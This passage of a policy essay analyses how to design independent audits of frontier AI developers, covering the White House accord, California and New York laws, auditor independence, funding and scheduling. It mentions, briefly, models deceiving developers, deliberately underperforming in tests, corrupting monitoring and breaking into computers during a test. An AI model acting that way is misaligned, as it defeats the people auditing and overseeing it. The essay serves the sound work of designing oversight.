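|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
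| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for an auditor to check. This order may be harmless, since an auditor could help write the standards, but she would then be judging her own work.

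The bigger weakness is that each company will choose and pay its auditor. When polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors left most breaches of the legal limit out of their reports. An AI company can likewise replace a strict auditor with a lenient one without telling the public why, although AI companies are more closely watched than Indian textile mills, and the news might report a serious problem that an auditor missed.

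The accord also depends on the people who signed it. The task force that set the dates belongs to the current administration, and a future president could lose interest in the accord without repealing anything. If an audit never happens, the only consequence is embarrassment if someone outside the company finds out.

### California and New York

Two states have gone further than the federal government, although neither requires an audit. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using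 their models internally.

SB 53 requires developers, not the state, to produce these risk summaries. The summaries cover activity inside the laboratory, which the EU's formal powers may not reach. However, they give the state the developer's own account of the risk, and SB 53 doesn't assign any agency to test models to check whether that account is true.

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unlike the EU's complaint form, California's system also lets any member of the public report an incident. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

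The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that broke into another company's computers during a test without hurting anyone might not meet either condition. Reporting an event like the Hugging Face attack to the Office of Emergency Services could therefore be voluntary.

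New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes duties on developers starting on 1 January 2027. Hochul secured changes that brought it close to SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department already examines banks, so the new office will have colleagues who know how to inspect reluctant companies. Whether it inspects AI developers will depend on its budget and who leads it.

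Federal officials have tried to remove state AI laws, so far with little direct effect on these two laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. An executive order can't displace a state law, since only Congress or a court can do that, and the accord of September 2026 didn't try to. The order could still discourage enforcement, because a state attorney general who sues a developer can now expect the federal government to side with the developer.

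### Local Law 144

New York City has the longest record of enforcing an AI audit requirement, though the law covers hiring software, not frontier models. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law.

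In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of that enforcement. The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in roughly two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the department properly.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Some of those employers might have a good defence, but even if half of them did, the department would have found about one violation in eight.

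The two complaints are easy to explain, because a candidate usually learns that software rejected her only if the employer tells her, as the law requires. The employers most likely to break the law are therefore the least likely to draw complaints. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. If an employer publishes nothing, only an official who asks can tell whether it is breaking the law or not covered by it.

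The audit also shows that proactive reviews aren't enough if officials don't know what to look for. The department checked 32 companies without waiting for complaints, but it missed nearly everything a second team found at the same companies. Assessing a frontier model is harder than checking a careers page for a missing notice.

### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The institutes do not enforce rules. Neither started with a legal power to demand access, so they tested models that developers agreed to share. Both changed their names and priorities in 2025, after a change of government in each country.

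In February 2025, seven months after Labour took office, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

In June 2025, under President Trump, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security". The centre's new remit included making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating national security risks, and assessing foreign AI systems.

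Neither government had to amend a law to make these changes, because no statute specified what its institute had to examine. The changes resemble enforcement drift, although the institutes had no rules to enforce. The governments also announced them publicly, which makes them easier to defend than an unannounced cut in inspections. Much of the technical work continued because cyberattacks and biological weapons were already priorities.

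The narrower remits still leave gaps. An institute that doesn't focus on bias won't supply the kind of test that might have helped New York City check its hiring tools. Lutnick's department also told the American centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is in tension with its testing role, because it has to evaluate American models while arguing against some of the rules that other governments apply to them.

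## Designing a frontier AI audit mandate that lasts

Illinois has come closer than any other US state to guaranteeing an outside check on frontier AI developers. Its law of July 2026 will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. But the law names no body to decide who qualifies as an auditor, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Yearly audits can lapse, as mine inspections and nursing-home surveys have, unless the law also settles who carries them out, who pays and what happens when an audit is missed.

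### What auditors would check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan so far. It proposes that outside experts with confidential access verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with the law, industry standards and their own policies. The audits would cover deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended model behavior, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

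Auditors would examine the whole company, because a developer runs many versions of its models at once. If they examined only its public chatbot, they could correctly find it safe but miss a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. Even a model that auditors have tested can become riskier if the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far to trust an audit.

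| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, safety records, interviews with staff | Undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Everything relevant, including records of computer use | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
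| 4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and short-notice site visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers now and level 2 soon for the most advanced. When they wrote, nobody could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. A mandate should name the level it requires. Otherwise, an overseer short of money could replace six level 2 audits with six level 1 audits and report the same number of audits.

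Developers reasonably worry about leaks, so auditors might work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements. If a company withholds evidence without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a formal result, so that a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

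To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would ban payment that depends on the result, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and make people wait before moving between auditor and developer. At level 3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay. They thought there was too little evidence to recommend a specific funding model, but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The White House accord, by contrast, lets each company hire its own auditor. Several contributors to the Brundage paper work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and would gain business from a mandate, but that work has also shown them what access evaluators lack.

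### Private verifiers or public examiners

Some proposals rely on government-licensed private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers opt in to certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but a developer with something to hide could stay out. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

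ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from a US advocacy group, proposes starting with government examiners. It compares them to the Federal Reserve teams that continuously supervise the largest banks.

| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | A licensed private verifier | The government at first, with accredited private verifiers later |
| Who picks the examiner | The developer | The government at first; later each side picks one verifier |
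| Minimum frequency | A report every six months | Scheduled reviews, with no interval given in the summary of the plan |
| Extra examinations | When the Commerce Department orders one or the verifier's findings go out of date | After incidents or whistleblowers' reports |
| Who judges whether safeguards are good enough | The verifier | Only the government |

Private auditing is more exposed to pressure from clients, and public auditing to budget cuts. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US testing institute, as too small for reliable assessment. On Brundage and colleagues' rough figures, level 2 audits of six developers would cost at least $6 million a year, or 40% of that budget. According to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale,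 so neither approach has a track record.

The proposals also differ in whom they cover. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller developers with more than $50 million in revenue need a yearly compliance audit. Neither requirement would cover a laboratory that spends billions on research and sells nothing. ARI's test has no revenue minimum, so it would cover such a laboratory once it trains a large enough model and spends $100 million a year on training.

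### What older fields did not face

A frontier mandate might cover only six companies, whereas the mine inspectorate had 731 underground coal mines to visit in 2006. The overseer could therefore audit every developer each year and would only need to choose the dates at random. But each missed audit would leave a sixth of the industry unexamined that year, and each company is rich enough to fight the overseer.

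The systems also change faster than mines or kitchens. Leading developers release a model about every two months, as Kalkar and colleagues note, so about six releases could occur between yearly audits.

Few people can audit frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised institutes and non-profits employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess its safety, over 100 of them at Britain's institute. Many move in the same professional and social circles as developers' staff, and often share their ideas about which risks matter. Developers can also hire them away.

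Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the quality of an audit. A journalist can visit a restaurant that has just passed an inspection, but she can't examine a developer's internal model. Some secrecy is necessary, since a test loses its value once a developer has trained a model on the questions.

Finally, auditors depend on the same few clients. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. A firm whose only income came from auditing all six developers for equal fees would earn 16.7% of it from each, or half from each if it audited only two.

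### What starts an audit

A mandate needs three triggers for an audit: a scheduled date, a major change to a model, and a serious incident or credible tip. Scheduled audits protect against a slide into purely reactive work, in which the overseer examines only the developers that report their own accidents.

Audits triggered by model releases can overwhelm an overseer. Suppose it has 2,400 auditor-days a year, a full audit takes 200 and a spot check takes 50. If six developers each release six models a year, spot-checking all 36 would take 1,800 days, and fully auditing them would take 7,200. The overseer would soon look for a narrower definition of a major change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write that definition, so new leaders could narrow it without asking Congress.

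Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when a model or its safeguards change enough to undermine the audit's findings. If hospitals and government departments refuse to buy AI services without a valid certificate, the developer has a reason to demand its next audit. Someone would then be waiting for the audit, which isn't true of most proactive work. But a developer that badly needs a certificate will also press the auditor to hurry.

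### How often, and with how much warning

The law should require at least one full audit of each developer every 12 months. This protects against leaders who want to cut audits and against a pause before an election. But inspectors under pressure can meet a quota by making superficial visits, as mine inspectors did, or by auditing the product with the fewest problems each year. The law should therefore define what a full audit must contain, including a list of the developer's models, both public and internal, and checks on a sample of them.

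Start and end dates matter too. The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for the licensing rules, but the duty to hire a verifier does not begin until a year after the department licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on work. An official who never issued that licence would postpone every verifier's report without missing a deadline. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That gives Congress a chance to fix an outdated law, but audits could also end because legislators were busy with something else.

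Unannounced checks counter a different kind of drift, in which auditors keep visiting but find less because developers have learned when to prepare. An auditor can check without notice whether the model customers use is the one she tested, whether its safeguards are still on, and whether records of computing use match the training runs the developer declared.

Auditors can do some unannounced testing through an ordinary customer account, as long as the company can't recognise it. A model may also deliberately perform worse when tested, which a surprise visit alone will not reveal. For deeper checks, auditors need access that is already in place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes evaluators who work inside the company continuously, with the same access as staff who do similar work. These evaluators can make unannounced checks more easily, but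 they may lose some independence by working alongside the people they assess.

### Who sends and pays the auditor

Developers should pay for audits but not choose their auditors. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, a law would require developers to pay into a pooled fund, and a separate administrator would pick a qualified auditor for each audit. A developer could object to an auditor only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill. Auditors would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for finding more failures. An oversight body would review a mix of randomly chosen, high-stakes and disputed audits.

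Like the rules in the Gujarat experiment, these counter a softening of findings. The cost to developers would be small. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, a $1 million yearly audit would add up to about 0.03% of that spending.

The FRONTIER Act bans payment that depends on the result of the yearly compliance audit, and would license only verifiers that can show they are independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose its verifier, so a verifier could still lose its contract by displeasing the developer.

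A pooled fund has its own weakness, because whoever controls it controls most of the auditors' income. A government that dislikes strict findings could stop giving work to the strictest auditor. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the fund to be governed separately, with published rules for assigning work. In the United States, that separation is harder to secure now that presidents can dismiss most regulators at will.

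The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to check the developer carefully. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. Insurance is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that most of these proposals are meant to prevent.

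### Rotation

Rotating auditors counters the familiarity that develops between them and the developers they audit. The FRONTIER Act's verification rules don't limit how long a developer can keep the same verifier, and Kalkar and colleagues would use rotation as one way to share out assignments. The evidence from medical device plants and company audits favours changing individual inspectors and auditors often but changing the organisations they work for rarely.

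A strict rule could fail because there are too few auditors. If three organisations are qualified and one loses its licence, the other two would each have three developers to audit, and neither would have much time to learn a new company. Developers may also object to an auditor who comes straight from a rival and knows its secrets.

ARI's final phase offers a way around this, although ARI doesn't present it as one. Each developer would have two verifiers, one it chose and one the government assigned. Replacing only the assigned verifier every few years would let the other keep its knowledge of the company. The government would settle disagreements between the two, which would also help it notice if the long-serving verifier had become lenient.

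Rules for individuals need similar flexibility. A long ban on hiring former developer staff could exclude many of the few people with the right skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions without leading an audit.

### Ring-fenced days

Incident investigations can displace scheduled audits even if the law sets a minimum, just as complaints displaced nursing-home surveys. Suppose the overseer with 2,400 auditor-days also has to investigate incidents, at 150 days each.

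In a year with four incidents, inquiries take 600 days and the six audits take 1,200, which leaves time for 12 spot checks. With ten incidents, inquiries take 1,500 days. Only four audits and two spot checks fit into the remaining 900, so two developers go unaudited. If the law reserves 1,200 days for audits, all six go ahead, but two of the inquiries have to wait.

| | Four incidents | Ten incidents | Ten incidents, 1,200 days reserved for audits |
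|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries carried out | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Full audits | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Spot checks | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Incidents waiting | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The ring-fence preserves the audits but displaces the spot checks and the two inquiries. If the overseer picks a developer at random for each check, a developer's chance of going a year without one is 11% with 12 checks, 69% with two and 100% with none. Reserving another 300 days would guarantee six checks but leave time for only six inquiries, so four incidents would have to wait.

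Some incidents are urgent, so the law should let the overseer borrow days reserved for audits if it publishes its reasons and makes up the missed audit early the next year. Borrowing one audit's 200 days would cover one of the waiting inquiries and one spot check. Officials may start to call every incident urgent, so the law should also cap borrowing at, say, one audit a year.

Kalkar and colleagues would add a separate reserve fund for incidents and retesting, which the companies that pay into it could not veto. In the ten-incident year, the overseer would need 3,300 days to do all its work, 900 more than it has. At 200 working days a year, that is only four or five extra auditors, but an overseer can't find them in the middle of a crisis, so it would need contracts with outside specialists in advance.

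ARI wants the government to always conduct a share of all examinations itself so that it keeps its skills. But under a fixed share, the number of government examinations can fall with the total, so a mandate should also set a minimum number.

### Publication and missed audits

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 30 days to publish a summary of each verifier's report and a redacted copy. Federal and participating state officials could request a review of redactions they thought excessive. These rules would make it harder to soften findings unnoticed, but the developer would still publish its own summary. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, publish at least quarterly and allow only narrow redactions. Even then, evaluators who need the company's cooperation next year may word their findings mildly.

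The overseer should also publish non-confidential figures, including how many audits were due, how many were completed, the assurance level and length in days of each, and which companies refused access. If the average audit falls from 200 days to 120, readers can then see the cut even if the number of audits hasn't changed.

When the overseer misses an audit, it should have to publish an explanation within 30 days, and the audit should remain due. This makes it harder to abandon audits quietly, but the overseer could still blame "resource constraints" in the same words every year. The explanation should therefore state how many staff days the audit was short and what the staff did instead.

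It is harder to decide what a developer may do while it waits for an evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release, but would let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline for lack of staff or equipment. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this rule, though it is fair that a company shouldn't suffer for a government's delays. But the rule would also let a government weaken the mandate without changing the law, by cutting CAISI's budget.

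Requiring an evaluation before release would give developers a reason to lobby for a well-funded evaluator, but also to press it for quick approvals. A compromise would be to allow release but withhold the certificate until the audit, so customers could see that the model hadn't been checked. This would have little effect on developers whose customers don't ask for certificates.

The FRONTIER Act would also have GAO report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. This outside assessment would be valuable, but it would add another mandate to an office that already chooses little of its own work.

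### Box-ticking and ageing standards

A reasonable objection to fixed audits is that they become routine. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Goodhart's law, which says that people who know the measure will work towards it rather than its purpose. If auditors always test whether a model refuses the same 500 dangerous requests, a developer can train the model to refuse those 500.

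In reply, they propose standardising the steps of an audit but leaving auditors free to choose their own tests, keep them secret and widen the inquiry when they find something odd. Developers would promise not to train models on the test questions. An "auditor of auditors", like the board that inspects US accounting firms, could repeat an audit with the same access and compare results. Repeating a full audit would take 200 days, a twelfth of the example overseer's capacity, so the overseer would usually have to repeat a random sample of tests instead.

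Letting auditors choose their own tests makes box-ticking less likely, but it also makes lenient work harder to spot, because two auditors who use different tests can honestly reach different answers. Routine checks, such as whether a company has declared all its models or switched off a safeguard, have some value here because their answers are clear.

The other objection is that standards take years to write while AI changes within months. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, replies that the FRONTIER Act doesn't fix any testing method in law. The bill would require developers to keep a model's catastrophic risks low enough that its expected benefits outweigh them. The department would review its rules for developers' safety plans every year and revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. The bill's goal will age well partly because it is vague,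 but that vagueness also leaves the verifier to decide how much benefit justifies how much risk. If the department has licensed only two or three verifiers, it may hesitate to revoke a licence.

ARI would have the regulator update its standards on a fixed cycle and never let them fall below a level already set. This would stop a new leader from lowering them, but it could keep a requirement in place after better science has made it pointless. ARI would allow technical rules to loosen if safety margins stayed the same, but it is unclear how anyone would measure those margins. Kalkar and colleagues are more cautious, and would phase in requirements as researchers validate the tests and make auditors disclose when no reliable method exists.

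The objection that audit rules become outdated applies mainly to tests. The frequency of audits, the right of access, the choice of auditor and the duty to publish depend much less on how AI works, so a legislature can fix them in statute and leave the tests to a technical body. That body also needs a deadline for reviewing its tests and a duty to publish the results, because a regulator with no deadline can leave its tests unchanged for years.
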